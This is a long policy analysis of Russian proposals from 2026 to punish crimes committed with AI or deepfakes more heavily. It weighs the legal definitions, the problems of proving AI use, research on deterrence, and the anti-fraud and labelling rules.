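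Fake faces are no easier to spot. Gray and colleagues (2025) tested 664 people in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. People with ordinary ability identified only 31% of synthetic faces as fake, below the 50% expected from guessing. "Super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, identified 41%. After five minutes of training on typical errors in generated images, the two groups reached 51% and 64%, but newer software may no longer make those errors.

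These results fit earlier work by Diel and colleagues (2024), who pooled 56 papers with more than 86,000 participants in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* and found an overall accuracy of about 56%. Audio was slightly easier to judge than images. This supports Nilov and Pushkov's 2024 claim that an ordinary person can hardly tell a modern fake from reality.

These studies are less direct evidence of whether a mother would be fooled by a phone call that imitates her daughter's voice. The listeners mostly heard strangers, while a mother has known her daughter's voice for decades, which should help her. But the listeners also knew that some of the voices were fake and could listen calmly. The mother has no such warning, and she hears a voice begging for help over a poor line. Overall, her situation probably favours the fraudster, but none of the experiments tested it, and none used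 Russian victims.

Participants in these studies also didn't have to decide whether to send money. Someone who doesn't notice that a voice is artificial may still refuse to pay, or call the daughter back on her own number, while someone who doubts the voice may pay anyway for fear of ignoring a real emergency. An accuracy of 60% therefore can't be converted into a number of victims or an amount of money lost, but it does support Vedernikov's argument that a fake voice helps an offender pass for someone else.

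## Whether courts can define and prove the use of AI

Listeners in experiments often mistake a cloned voice for a real one, so a court must identify clones more reliably than they do before it can punish someone more heavily for using one. It must first know what the law means by AI or a deepfake, and the proposals define these terms very differently. The broadest wording is the easiest to apply in court, but it would also cover crimes in which AI did no extra harm.

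### The definition in the framework law

President Putin signed the framework law on AI, Federal Law No. 243-FZ, in July 2026. According to *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), a summary by the law firm sl.legal, the law defines AI as a set of technological solutions that imitates human cognitive functions and gets results at least comparable to those of human intellectual activity. The sponsors of the August bill could have used this definition, since the law came out more than two weeks before Ведомости reported their bill, but it is not known whether they did.

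Parliament wrote the definition for a law that supports an industry, and it would work badly in sentencing. A chatbot clearly meets it, and a map service that predicts traffic and chooses a route probably does too. The definition fits voice-cloning programs least well, although they worry legislators most. A defence lawyer could argue that copying the sound of a voice isn't a cognitive function, though a court would probably reject that argument.

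The law's narrower definition, which covers large general-purpose models, would work less well in a criminal bill. To qualify, a program must perform many intellectual tasks at a human level, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). A bill using that definition would cover chatbots but miss the typical voice cloner.

Lawyers' summaries of the law mention no definition of a deepfake. This gap is behind the Government's objection to the LDPR bill, which Российская газета summarised in July. The Government said that other legislation does not regulate technologies for faking identity, so bringing the term into criminal law would create substantial risks that courts apply it wrongly. That objection would be fair against a bill that simply says "deepfake", but it is weaker against the LDPR bill because the bill's reported wording describes the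 material itself, so a judge would not need another law to define the term.

The same article reports that the Supreme Court, in its view of the LDPR bill, saw few criminal cases involving AI and therefore thought it more sensible to make deepfake use an element of particular crimes, such as fraud, than to add it to Article 63. The small number of cases is hard to reconcile with the Interior Ministry's figure of 4,000 victims in five months, unless most of those frauds never reach a court or the case files don't mention AI. With so few cases, judges have also had little practice in deciding what counts as a deepfake.

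### Four test cases

Four cases show how far the wordings differ:

- A man clones a young woman's voice and persuades her mother to send money.
- A man threatens to burn his neighbour's car unless the neighbour pays him, and has a chatbot correct the letter.
- A robber uses a map service with AI to choose his way out of town.
- A comedian posts an AI-made video in which a governor sings about his own bribes.

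The August bill cannot be tested in the same way without its text. The one-sentence summary in Vedomosti would cover all four cases if read broadly, but only the cloned voice and the video if read narrowly.

One proposal in the table comes from outside parliament. *Technology of Deepfake* (Stepanov and Basangov, 2026), an article on evidence, suggests adding an entry to Article 63 for crimes that use a person's image, voice or biometric data generated or modified by AI. Stepanov and Basangov are researchers at a legal institute attached to the Russian Government.

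| Wording | Cloned voice | Corrected letter | Robber's map | Satirical video, if a court finds defamation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDPR bill of July 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Investigative Committee's draft | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Bill of 2024 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Stepanov and Basangov's entry | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Did the AI add to the harm? | Yes | Hardly | Hardly | Only if viewers believed it |

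Three of the wordings do not cover the letter because it contains no image or voice, but the Committee's much broader draft would. Yet a letter with spelling mistakes would have frightened the neighbour just as much. A chatbot might be more useful to a blackmailer who writes poor Russian, particularly if he is pretending to be someone else, but the draft does not distinguish between the two cases.

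It is less clear whether the robber's map would count, because he used it before the robbery rather than during it. In December 2022, the Supreme Court told lower courts how to apply articles that already raise the penalty for using the internet. It said that even one deliberate online act that creates the conditions for the crime is enough for the heavier penalty. If judges read the Committee's wording the same way, checking a route on a phone would count, even though a paper map would have worked as well.

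The Interior Ministry's plan cannot be tested properly without a text. It would probably cover the comedian, because its named examples include defamation, but it might not cover the cloned voice, since the reports don't mention fraud.

Senator Sheikin's condition, that AI was used directly in the crime and made it larger or more harmful, distinguishes between these cases better than any of the wordings in the table. It would cover the cloned voice but not the map, and it would cover the video only if someone took it seriously.

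### Ordinary users

On the day Bastrykin announced the Committee's draft, Kashinskaya asked in her report for BFM what it would mean for ordinary people who use these technologies every day. Tkachev, a deputy, said that lawful use is not a crime. Another deputy, Tolmachev, told Life.ru that nobody would be punished merely for using AI. He said the draft was aimed at criminals who use neural networks to violate other people's rights, blackmail or defraud them, and at those who break into accounts and protected systems.

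They are right that the draft would not penalize lawful use, such as a student having a chatbot write an essay or someone using a VPN for work.

But the deputies' reply doesn't help people who commit minor crimes with ordinary technology. Suppose two neighbours quarrel and one sends the other a credible death threat by text message. Article 119 already makes this a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years, but a first-time offender cannot normally go to prison for it. Under the Committee's wording, he could go to prison for texting the threat but not for shouting it over the fence. Despite Bastrykin's assurance about merely formal use of a smartphone, the judge would decide whether to spare him.

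Ilyukhin reported that Tkachev reads the draft as covering only technologies that hide traces or defeat protective systems. This would exclude the text message, the chatbot and the map. It might also exclude the cloned voice, because a man who uses it to deceive a mother does not bypass any protective system and is not necessarily harder to trace. A voice clone that fools a bank's identity check would fit Tkachev's test much better.

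### Satire and other political speech

None of these proposals would affect the comedian unless a court first convicted him of an offence. Defamation requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false, and nobody is likely to believe that a governor actually sang about taking bribes. Prosecutors could try other articles, such as Article 319, which punishes public insults to officials in connection with their duties and does not require that anyone be deceived. Article 319 carries no prison term, so an aggravating circumstance could lead only to a heavier fine or more compulsory labour.

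No documented Russian prosecution for a political deepfake has been found, so the risk has to be judged from how the authorities have treated other speech. In 1995 prosecutors opened a criminal case over *Kukly*, a television puppet show that had portrayed the country's leaders as tramps, but dropped it within months. In 2021 a Moscow court fined the opposition leader Alexei Navalny 850,000 rubles for defaming a war veteran who had appeared in a video promoting constitutional changes. Navalny had called the people in the video traitors. The court treated this as a false statement of fact, though most people would call it an opinion. A judge who took the same approach to satire could convict the comedian of defamation, and the AI rule would then apply.

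The case of Alexei Gorinov, a Moscow municipal councillor, shows how much a qualifying element can increase the sentence in a speech case. In July 2022 a court sentenced him to seven years in prison for remarks about the war in Ukraine at a council meeting. The basic offence of spreading false information about the armed forces then had a maximum of three years. The court could exceed that only because it found qualifying elements, including the use of his official position. The case did not involve AI, but if parliament made deepfake use a qualifying element of the same article, a deepfake video could lengthen a sentence in a similar way.

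Facial recognition, which the authorities present as a tool against crime, has also been used against critics. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Russia* (2026), a survey of AI in criminal justice, describes cameras that help officers identify dissidents as well as suspects, and a system in the Moscow metro that has flagged journalists for detention. Moving abroad may not fully protect a satirist either. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian lawmakers advance bill to punish citizens abroad* (2026) reported that a bill that passed its second reading in May would let the security forces freeze the assets of emigrants convicted under certain political articles.

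The Supreme Court's preferred approach is the safest for speech if parliament applies it only to fraud. All the other proposals would cover at least defamation, and none of them, as reported, has an exception for satire. Nikishin notes in his slides that the European Union's AI Act treats parody and satire more leniently in its rules on labelling deepfakes.

Russia's framework law could help the comedian. From 1 March 2027, sites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let people mark their posts as made with AI, according to sl.legal. Marking is voluntary, but a comedian who did it could show that he never meant to deceive anyone. A criminal bill could go further and make a clear label a complete defence against the heavier penalty. This wouldn't hinder fraud prosecutions, because fraudsters don't label their fakes.

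### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Prosecutors must prove an aggravating circumstance like any other important fact, and the court must resolve any remaining doubt in the defendant's favour. Under a rule on deepfakes, prosecutors would have to show that the material was synthetic, that the defendant knew this, and that he used it in the crime.

In the cloned-voice case, it is easy to show that the daughter never made the call. She can testify to that, and phone records can support her. This proves that someone imitated her, but not that the caller used AI. The caller may have had an accomplice who was a good mimic, or fear may have led the mother to mistake another voice for her daughter's. A live imitation would fall outside the LDPR bill.

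If nobody recorded the call, a forensic laboratory has nothing to examine. The best evidence would then be whatever is on the man's own devices, such as samples of the daughter's voice, an account with a cloning service or the finished audio file. A confession would help, but Russian law does not allow a conviction on a confession alone.

The person who made a voice clone knows it is one. A hired caller who plays files sent to him could say he thought an actress had recorded them, and prosecutors would need messages or witnesses to disprove it. Someone who forwards a fake video of an official taking a bribe may believe it is real. If so, he has not committed defamation, and the heavier penalty would not apply.

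Finally, a clone on the man's laptop doesn't show that he used it on this victim. He might have made it, decided it was poor and sent a text message instead. If he created the file an hour before the call and the mother remembers hearing the words in it, the evidence that he used it is fairly strong, but without such details, linking the file to the crime is largely guesswork.

Under the Committee's draft, prosecutors could avoid nearly all of this work. The man made a phone call, so he used communication technology, and the phone company's records prove it. This is an advantage of the broad wording, but it comes from punishing the use of communication technology rather than the clone. Sheikin's condition would require the most evidence.

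Under the LDPR bill, a blackmailer who threatens to publish a fake nude faces a heavier penalty than one who threatens to publish a real photograph. This gives him a reason to claim that the fake is genuine, and the victim may have to help prove in court that it doesn't show her body. The 2024 bill would spare her this because it covers real images as well as fakes, though that breadth seemed a weakness for other crimes.

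Whether AI use is a qualifying element or an aggravating circumstance also affects how closely a court checks the evidence. If it is a qualifying element, a defendant might accept an untested allegation of AI use to get the shorter sentence of a simplified trial. The judge in such a trial can still examine evidence on aggravating circumstances.

### Stepanov and Basangov on standards of evidence

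Stepanov and Basangov are mainly concerned with deepfakes presented to courts as genuine evidence. They argue that the three traditional tests of evidence (relevance, admissibility and reliability) no longer protect courts from these deepfakes.

The relevance requirement doesn't keep out fakes because a forger can design one to match what the court needs, such as a video in which a borrower admits receiving money and promises to return it. Admissibility concerns how the evidence was obtained, so a lawfully intercepted phone call can pass even if one of the voices is synthetic. Reliability means that the content is true, and courts have relied on experts to check this by looking for signs of editing. A fully generated video has no edits and no original to compare it with, so the expert can report only that there are no signs of alteration. The forensic scholar Elena Galyashina pointed out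 in 2014 that this doesn't mean there was no alteration.

Under one proposal, the side that presents a recording would have to document its history from the device to the courtroom, with metadata and a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Without that history, courts would presume that AI had generated the recording and could not base a judgment on it unless other evidence supported it. The judge would still make the final assessment.

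This is a sensible precaution against forged evidence, but it would have a perverse effect if courts used the same presumption to decide whether a crime involved a deepfake. Suppose the mother recorded the call on an old phone and her son forwarded the file to the police through two messaging apps. Because the file's history is broken, the court would presume that the voice was synthetic, and the man would face a heavier sentence because of the family's poor record-keeping. Stepanov and Basangov say that their presumption only redistributes the burden of proof and does not favour the prosecution. That may be true when the prosecution has to show that its own recording is authentic, but here the presumption would favour the prosecution. If parliament adopts both the presumption and their entry in Article 63, it should not let courts use the presumption to establish that the entry applies.

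They also describe the "liar's dividend", the advantage that a dishonest party gets from the existence of deepfakes. Someone filmed committing a crime can claim that the video is fake, and without certified detection methods the claim is hard to refute. Fakes have also deceived people in real disputes. In a British divorce case, a wife submitted a recording in which her husband seemed to threaten her, and experts found that part of it was synthetic. An American school suspended its head over a recording of racist remarks that a colleague with a grudge had faked.

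Russian procedure is not well prepared for either problem. Stepanov and Basangov point out that the Criminal Procedure Code still refers to film reels and video cassettes. In May 2026 the Supreme Court told parties in civil cases to disclose when they had obtained evidence with AI, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes that this requirement would apply to criminal cases only by analogy. The institute also found no compulsory training on AI for judges, prosecutors or police.

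The two researchers also propose a separate offence of making and distributing a deepfake without the subject's consent, for gain or from "other base motives". The maximum sentence would be two years, or five if the offender spread it on the internet. Almost everyone who publishes a deepfake does so online, so the usual maximum would be five years. The comedian might fall outside the offence because of his motive, but a court would have to decide whether wanting to mock a governor counts as a base motive.

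### How reliable forensic detection is

Stepanov and Basangov say that Russian experts have no approved method for detecting deepfakes. Older methods look for traces of human editing, and newer generators avoid faults, such as unnatural blinking, that used to reveal deepfakes. The Interior Ministry was testing detection software in July 2026, according to the Oxford survey. No accuracy figures from those tests have been found, and no error rates have been found for Russian forensic laboratories in 2025 or 2026.

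The best available figures come from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025), which tested detectors on fakes that people had actually circulated online. Leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. The score measures how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine files, and guessing earns half of a perfect score, so falls of that size leave little useful ability. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic analysts. Both detectors and fakes have changed since then, but the study shows why a vendor's results on its own test files are a poor guide to how its detector will perform on the recordings police receive.

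Even a fairly good voice-clone detector could mislead a court. A hypothetical detector might recognise 90% of clones and wrongly flag 10% of real voices. If police ran it on 1,000 recorded scam calls, 100 of which used a clone, it would correctly flag 90 clones but also flag 90 of the 900 real voices, so half of its positive results would be wrong. Real phone calls could be harder to classify because compression removes some of the detail that a detector relies on. A positive result might justify searching a suspect's computer, but it shouldn't be enough to lengthen a sentence.

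Stepanov and Basangov are similarly cautious about images. When most signs point to manipulation, they advise the examiner to record it as probable rather than proven and to ask for an independent examination. A criminal court needs more than a probability to hold the manipulation against a defendant.

Compulsory labels would not solve the problem. On 10 June 2026 the Duma rejected a bill to require them on AI-made video, as Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026) records. Anton Gorelikin, deputy chair of its information policy committee, had said in April that scammers "would not label anything", according to Business Magazine's *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online* (2026). He is right about scammers, but under the Communist bill of August 2026, the output of large models might carry a mark even when the user is a criminal. A criminal could still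 choose a small voice cloner that runs on his own computer, so the absence of a mark would not rule out the use of AI.

### Reaching the people behind the caller

Vedernikov proposes holding the maker of the fake, the organisers and those who profit liable along with the caller, each according to their role. This creates a separate problem of proof. Antipov comments that investigators can more easily find the person who called the victim, sent the video or received the money. Those who prepared the fake, passed it on, coordinated the fraud or divided the proceeds are much harder to identify, so some of them may never appear in the case.

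Even after investigators find a maker who sells voice clones to anyone who pays, prosecutors must show that he knew about the fraud or at least understood what his customer intended. An order for "a crying woman asking her mother for money" would be strong evidence, but an order for a woman reading a neutral text would not, because the caller could have typed in the plea later. Stepanov and Basangov add that a maker can hide behind a VPN or a foreign server, and that Russian investigators may be unable to get the original device or its metadata from another country.

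The organiser may never have used or heard the clone, so prosecutors would need evidence that he knew his callers used one before they could hold it against him. A member of the gang could supply that evidence, but if he had knowingly used the clone himself, a new entry in Article 63 would give him less reason to cooperate.

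## Whether longer sentences would reduce deepfake crime

Even when a court can prove that a caller used a cloned voice, a longer sentence reduces crime only if it deters other people or keeps the caller from reoffending. Alexander Bastrykin relies mainly on deterrence when he complains, as Вести reported, that Russian law has no universal rule that effectively prevents such crimes. He is right that there is no universal rule, but the reports of his interview give no evidence for his assumption that one would prevent crime.

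### What research on deterrence has found

Criminologists separate the severity of a punishment from its certainty, which is the chance that an offender is caught and punished. In theory, increasing either one can raise the expected punishment by the same amount. If police catch one fraudulent caller in four and courts sentence each one caught to 12 months, a caller can expect an average of three months in prison per fraud. Raising the sentence to 16 months would increase that average to four months, and so would catching one caller in three.

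Real offenders don't seem to make this calculation. In his review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. Nearly all the evidence for certainty concerned the chance of being caught, not what the courts did afterwards. The economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary reached a similar conclusion in their review, *Criminal Deterrence* (2017). Anthony Doob and Cheryl Webster went further in *Sentence Severity and Crime* (2003), arguing that researchers should accept that harsher sentences have no effect on the level of crime.

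In a separate study of American cities, Chalfin and McCrary estimated that a 10% increase in police reduces violent crime by about 3.4% and property crime by 1.7%. Harsher sentences often have a smaller effect, even when the increase is large. David Lee and McCrary found that young offenders' odds of offending in Florida fell by only about 2% when they turned 18 and faced adult sentences.

Some good studies find that harsher penalties can reduce crime. In 2006 Italy released thousands of prisoners early, on the condition that anyone who reoffended would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova (2009) found that each extra month left on the old sentence made a former prisoner 1.3% less likely to reoffend within seven months. But these people knew exactly what they faced and the police already knew them, while a phone fraudster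 probably doesn't know about the penalties under Article 63.

The closest test of a bill like the LDPR's comes from American laws that add prison time when an offender carries a gun. The parallel also fits deputy Anton Tkachev's comparison of AI to a pistol. David Abrams (2012) found that the gun laws reduced gun robberies by about 5% within three years. Thomas Marvell and Carlisle Moody (1995) examined similar laws in most states and found little evidence that they worked.

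If a deepfake penalty reduced crime by as much as Abrams estimates the gun laws did, it would spare about 200 of the 4,000 victims that the Interior Ministry counted in five months of 2026. That reduction would be worthwhile, but the real one would probably be smaller. The gun laws added prison time directly, while a new entry in Article 63 would not raise the maximum sentence. A fraudster can also give up a voice clone more easily than a robber can give up his gun, for instance by hiring a good mimic, and some victims would then still lose their money.

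Nagin also argued that adding years to an already long sentence deters less than adding them to a short one. If so, the 2024 bill was most likely to deter small frauds, for which it would have raised the maximum from two years to six. Organised gangs already face ten years, so extra years would probably deter them least.

There is less research on computer crime, but *Booting the Booters* (2019), by Ben Collier and colleagues, examined services that knock websites offline for a fee. Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with the seizure of several services, reduced attacks by a third for at least ten weeks. The equivalent for deepfakes might be to target the people who sell voice clones to criminals.

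### How often Russian police solve computer crimes

Russian police usually solve 25% to 30% of registered cybercrimes in a year, according to *Анализ динамики киберпреступности в России* (Жарова and Анисимов, 2026). Their latest national figure is 25.9%, which prosecutors reported in October 2024. The rate reached 35.1% in the first quarter of 2023, but Жарова and Анисимов explain that it rises every January, partly because police finish cases left over from the previous year. No national figure for 2026 has been found, and nobody appears to publish one for deepfake crime.

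An offender's chance of being caught is lower than these figures suggest. Many victims never report the fraud, and police sometimes refuse to open a case when the loss is small. A case may also count as solved when police have caught only the courier.

Convictions for the crimes the Interior Ministry singled out are rare. According to Жарова and Анисимов, courts convicted 35 people under the article on malicious software in 2024 and 267 under the article on unlawful access to computer information. These figures may leave out people who were also convicted of a more serious crime. Even so, at current conviction numbers, a heavier penalty for AI-written malware would apply to a few dozen people a year.

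Russia introduced heavier penalties for theft from bank accounts in 2018. Registered IT crimes still rose from about 175,000 that year to about 510,000 in 2020, and thefts and frauds made up much of the increase. These figures are a crude test of the penalties, because Russians were also using bank cards more and the pandemic moved much of life online. The penalties may have prevented some thefts, but they did not stop the growth.

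Andrei Knyazev, who heads a Moscow law firm, said the Investigative Committee's proposal would probably help reduce crime, but he favoured putting more effort into catching offenders. He thought it would help more if the police set up specialised units and hired young people who understand the technology. In its headline on his remarks, Вести left out his qualification and stated that the proposal would reduce crime.

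The Interior Ministry created a cybercrime department in 2022. In October 2026 ПАИ, a news agency in Pskov, reported that during the year the department had broken up three criminal organisations that stole people's money, closed a major channel supplying SIM cards to criminals and caught developers who wrote malicious software for three gangs. The report did not include the share of cases solved, so it is unclear whether the average offender's chance of being caught has changed.

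### Offenders outside Russia

Longer sentences would do little to deter people the Russian police cannot arrest. Попов (2026), in *За полгода в РФ зарегистрировано наименьшее с начала СВО число IT-преступлений*, cites Igor Zubov, a deputy interior minister, as saying that the first fraud call centres appeared in Ukraine and deliberately targeted Russians. Zubov also said these centres often held people in conditions close to slavery. If that is true, some callers have little choice, and no sentence from a Russian court would deter them.

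Zubov speaks for a country at war with Ukraine, so his account needs independent support. Knyazev also said that many offenders are abroad. Kolomychenko (2026) argues in *Russia's Cyberfraud Epidemic Is Now a Political Issue* that the Russian state has too little leverage over international hacker groups and phone-scam networks. Her agreement with officials on this is notable because she is a critic of the government. None of them gives the share of offenders who work from abroad, and no such figure for deepfake crime has been found.

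The Criminal Code applies to foreigners who commit crimes against Russian citizens from abroad, and a Russian court can sometimes try them in their absence. But while the war lasts, Ukraine won't hand anyone over for trial in Moscow, so a call-centre worker there would in practice go unpunished, whatever maximum sentence the Code set.

Foreign gangs still need people in Russia to collect cash, lend out bank cards and supply SIM cards. Police can arrest these helpers, and the threat of prison might deter them. But a special penalty for deepfakes is poorly suited to deterring them, because most have probably never heard the cloned voice, and a court could not increase their sentences for it unless they knew about it.

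### The argument from gravity

Supporters can justify heavier sentences without relying on deterrence. Article 43 of the Criminal Code lists restoring social justice as the first aim of punishment, followed by reforming the offender and preventing new crimes. Article 6 requires a punishment to match the danger of the crime. On this view, a worse act deserves a longer sentence even if that sentence deters nobody else.

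Sergei Pashin, a retired federal judge, made a similar argument on the day Bastrykin announced his draft. He told Говорит Москва that using AI and other computer technology makes crimes more dangerous, and he called the proposal justified. This argument does not depend on the share of cases solved or the number of offenders abroad.

It does need a reason to think the crime is worse when the offender uses AI. The cruelty of some voice cloning is a good reason to punish it more heavily. A man who calls a mother in her daughter's cloned voice exploits her love for her child and puts her through real fear, even if he gets only 4,000 rubles. But a hired actress who imitated the daughter equally well would do the same harm, so the argument supports heavier punishment for cruel impersonation, with or without AI.

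The seriousness of a crime also limits how severely it should be punished. Someone who thinks sentences should fit the crime may accept that fraud using a cloned voice deserves more than two years, but still find the 2024 bill's six years too much for a small fraud.

Prison can also prevent crime by keeping offenders away from potential victims. This works less well for phone fraud than for burglary, because a prisoner with a smuggled phone can keep calling. Russian inmates did this often enough that parliament passed a law in 2021 allowing the authorities to have phone numbers used in prisons disconnected.

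### Rules for banks and phone companies

Russia has also taken or considered measures that would stop a deepfake crime before it succeeds. In the cloned-voice fraud, the man gets a recording of the daughter, clones her voice, phones the mother, persuades her to pay and moves the money through a bank account. The table shows where each measure could stop this fraud or a similar crime.

| Measure | Status | Step it could interrupt | Measured effect on deepfake crime |
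|---|---|---|---|
| Data sharing by banks, phone companies and online platforms | In operation | Reaching the victim, moving the money | None found |
| Single register of payment cards | In force from September 2026 | Moving and withdrawing the money | None found |
| Verified pages for charities | In force from September 2026 | Persuading donors through a copied page | None found |
| Labels added by users under the AI law | Due 1 March 2027 | Persuading people who see the fake online | Not yet in force |
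| Compulsory labels on AI-made video | Rejected 10 June 2026 | Persuading people who see the fake online | Never in force |
| Labels added by providers of large models | Bill submitted August 2026 | Making a fake that carries no mark | Not in force |
| Consent for AI likenesses in election campaigns | Passed April 2026 | Publishing the fake | None found |

State Duma speaker Vyacheslav Volodin announced the September 2026 rules on the Duma's website. He expects the card register to make it harder for criminals to move stolen money through other people's bank cards. Charities will be able to confirm their social media pages through Gosuslugi, the state services portal, so that donors can recognise a copied page. Banks will presumably have to report their cards to the register, but the announcement gives no details. It also sets out no new duties for telephone operators.

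Older anti-fraud rules are clearer. Since July 2024, banks have had to hold a transfer for two days if the recipient is in the central bank's database of fraudsters' accounts, and to refund the customer if they don't. Since September 2025, phone companies have had to display which business is calling. According to Российская газета's *Количество киберпреступлений в России снизилось на 120 тысяч* (2026), the largest banks, phone companies and platforms now also exchange data on suspicious numbers and payments automatically, and login codes for Gosuslugi no longer arrive during a phone call.

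The two-day delay could protect the mother by giving her time to ring her daughter, but it applies only if the man uses an account already in the database. The pause in sending codes would not help her, because the man is asking for money, not a code. A label on business calls would help more against a caller posing as a bank security officer than against one posing as a daughter. If the fraudster's number appears without the bank's name, the victim has a reason to hang up.

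A second package of anti-fraud measures became law in 2026, and ПАИ reported in October that officials had put together a third. In January, when the second was still under discussion, Kolomychenko wrote that it included a database of mobile phone serial numbers and a power to cut off suspicious devices. It is unclear how much of this is in the final version.

### Whether the anti-fraud rules have worked

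Registered IT crime has fallen sharply. TASS (2026), citing a Telegram post by the Interior Ministry's spokeswoman, reported that it was 11.8% lower in 2025 than in 2024. Ведомости's *Число IT-преступлений в России сократилось почти на 32% за девять месяцев* (2026) reports a further fall of 31.5% in the first nine months of 2026. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko credited anti-fraud measures for the fall in 2025, according to TASS. Интерфакс's *МВД сообщило о снижении числа киберпреступлений в РФ на 30%* (2026) reports that Deputy Interior Minister Andrei Khrapov credited restrictive measures with a 30% fall in 2025. That contradicts his ministry's figure of 11.8%, though he may have meant a later period.

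The anti-fraud rules cannot explain the whole fall in IT crime. Police registered 252,900 IT crimes in the first half of 2026, about 118,500 fewer than a year earlier. About a third of that fall came from online drug crimes, which have little to do with bank fraud. Попов reports that they fell by 62.2% to 24,100, or roughly 40,000 fewer cases. Theft and fraud also fell sharply, by 25.6%.

The amount of money stolen has not fallen along with the number of crimes. Banks stopped almost twice as many fraudulent transactions in 2025 as in 2024, but fraudsters still stole 6.4% more, or 29.3 billion rubles, according to Bank of Russia's *Measures to counter cyber fraud* (2026). Bank of Russia's *Antifraud measures* (2026) shows that they stole another 7.4 billion in the first three months of 2026, about a quarter of the 2025 total. Customers recovered only 5.7% of the money stolen in those three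 months, according to the Bank of Russia. If there are fewer crimes but losses have not fallen, that would fit Sberbank executive Stanislav Kuznetsov's observation that fraudsters now prepare longer schemes and steal more each time.

Kolomychenko rejects the official account of 2025. She cites a Sberbank forecast that scammers' takings would grow by more than 20% that year, to as much as 360 billion rubles, and a report by the mobile operator MTS that scam calls rose by 30%. But Grigorenko cited a survey in which half of Russians noticed fewer such calls. Kolomychenko wrote in January, before the larger fall of 2026, so her conclusion that nothing was reversing the trend may be out of date.

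Жарова and Анисимов found that monthly cybercrime began to fall in July 2025, a month after the law creating the data-sharing system took effect. The timing suggests the law may have helped, but it is hard to tell. The system was not due for a full launch until March 2026, and in August 2025 the authorities also blocked voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, which criminals commonly used to reach victims.

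In July 2025 it also became a crime to hand over a bank card for use in illegal schemes, and crime began to fall that same month. This is the best recent Russian evidence for Bastrykin's view. It would also fit the research on certainty of punishment, because police can trace a card directly to its owner. But too much changed that summer to credit any single measure.

New criminal liability can also make the crime figures look worse. Коммерсантъ reported in October 2026 that the number of teenagers involved in cybercrime had risen by 30% since the start of the year. The interior minister, Vladimir Kolokoltsev, attributed this partly to the new penalties for passing on payment cards and phone numbers. Some of these teenagers may have been counted only for acts that were not crimes two years earlier.

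### Labels on AI-made content

From 1 March 2027, the AI law will require large social networks, media outlets and marketplaces to let users label AI-made content. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) reports that users will not have to label it. Российская газета nevertheless presented the law as giving Russians tools against deepfakes, and quoted Grigorenko as saying the Government was already working on further measures to stop deepfake fraud.

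Fraudsters will not label their own fakes, and a scammer who phones a mother with a cloned voice never posts the clone on a platform. Voluntary labels could also do harm. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried a warning, readers were more likely to believe the false headlines without one. If people get used to seeing honest labels on AI videos, they may trust an unlabelled deepfake more, though nobody has tested this with the Russian rule.

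A bill to require labels on AI-made video entered the Duma in November 2025, and deputies rejected it the following June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Anton Gorelikin had argued that people would have to label 90% of the internet while scammers ignored the rule. The 90% looks like a figure of speech, since Business Magazine gives no source for it. His point about scammers applies only if the person who posts the video has to label it. A law could instead require platforms to find and label unlabelled fakes, but they would have to rely on detectors that still make many mistakes.

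The Communist deputies' bill, No. 1317978-8, would amend the new AI law to make whoever provides access to a large AI model responsible for labelling. The Government would decide what the label looks like and where it goes. Nina Ostanina and three colleagues submitted the bill on 17 August, according to Парламентская газета. РИА Новости reports that one of the bill's aims is to reduce crimes that AI-made material makes possible.

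This partly answers Gorelikin, because the mark would not depend on the criminal's cooperation. But a criminal could still switch to a small voice cloner, crop out a visible label or use a foreign model. Even a perfect mark inside an audio file would not help the mother, who only hears the voice. It would be more useful to investigators who later found the file on the man's laptop. No further steps on the bill are known.

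### AI likenesses in election campaigns

In April 2026 the Duma passed a law on AI in election campaigns. It allows campaign material to use an AI-made image or voice of a person only if that person is an adult Russian citizen who has agreed in writing, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026). Parties may use AI versions of their own candidates, and candidates may use AI versions of themselves.

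The rule is easier to enforce than a general ban on deepfakes because parties and candidates are identifiable and have something to lose. Officials can ask for the written consent without having to prove what the campaign intended. The rule also covers a harm that the fraud article misses, since a person whose face or voice a campaign uses may not lose any money. But it does little about an anonymous fake of a governor posted from abroad, which could damage an election more than a party's own leaflet. The September 2026 Duma election was the law's first national test, but no count of complaints or violations has been found.
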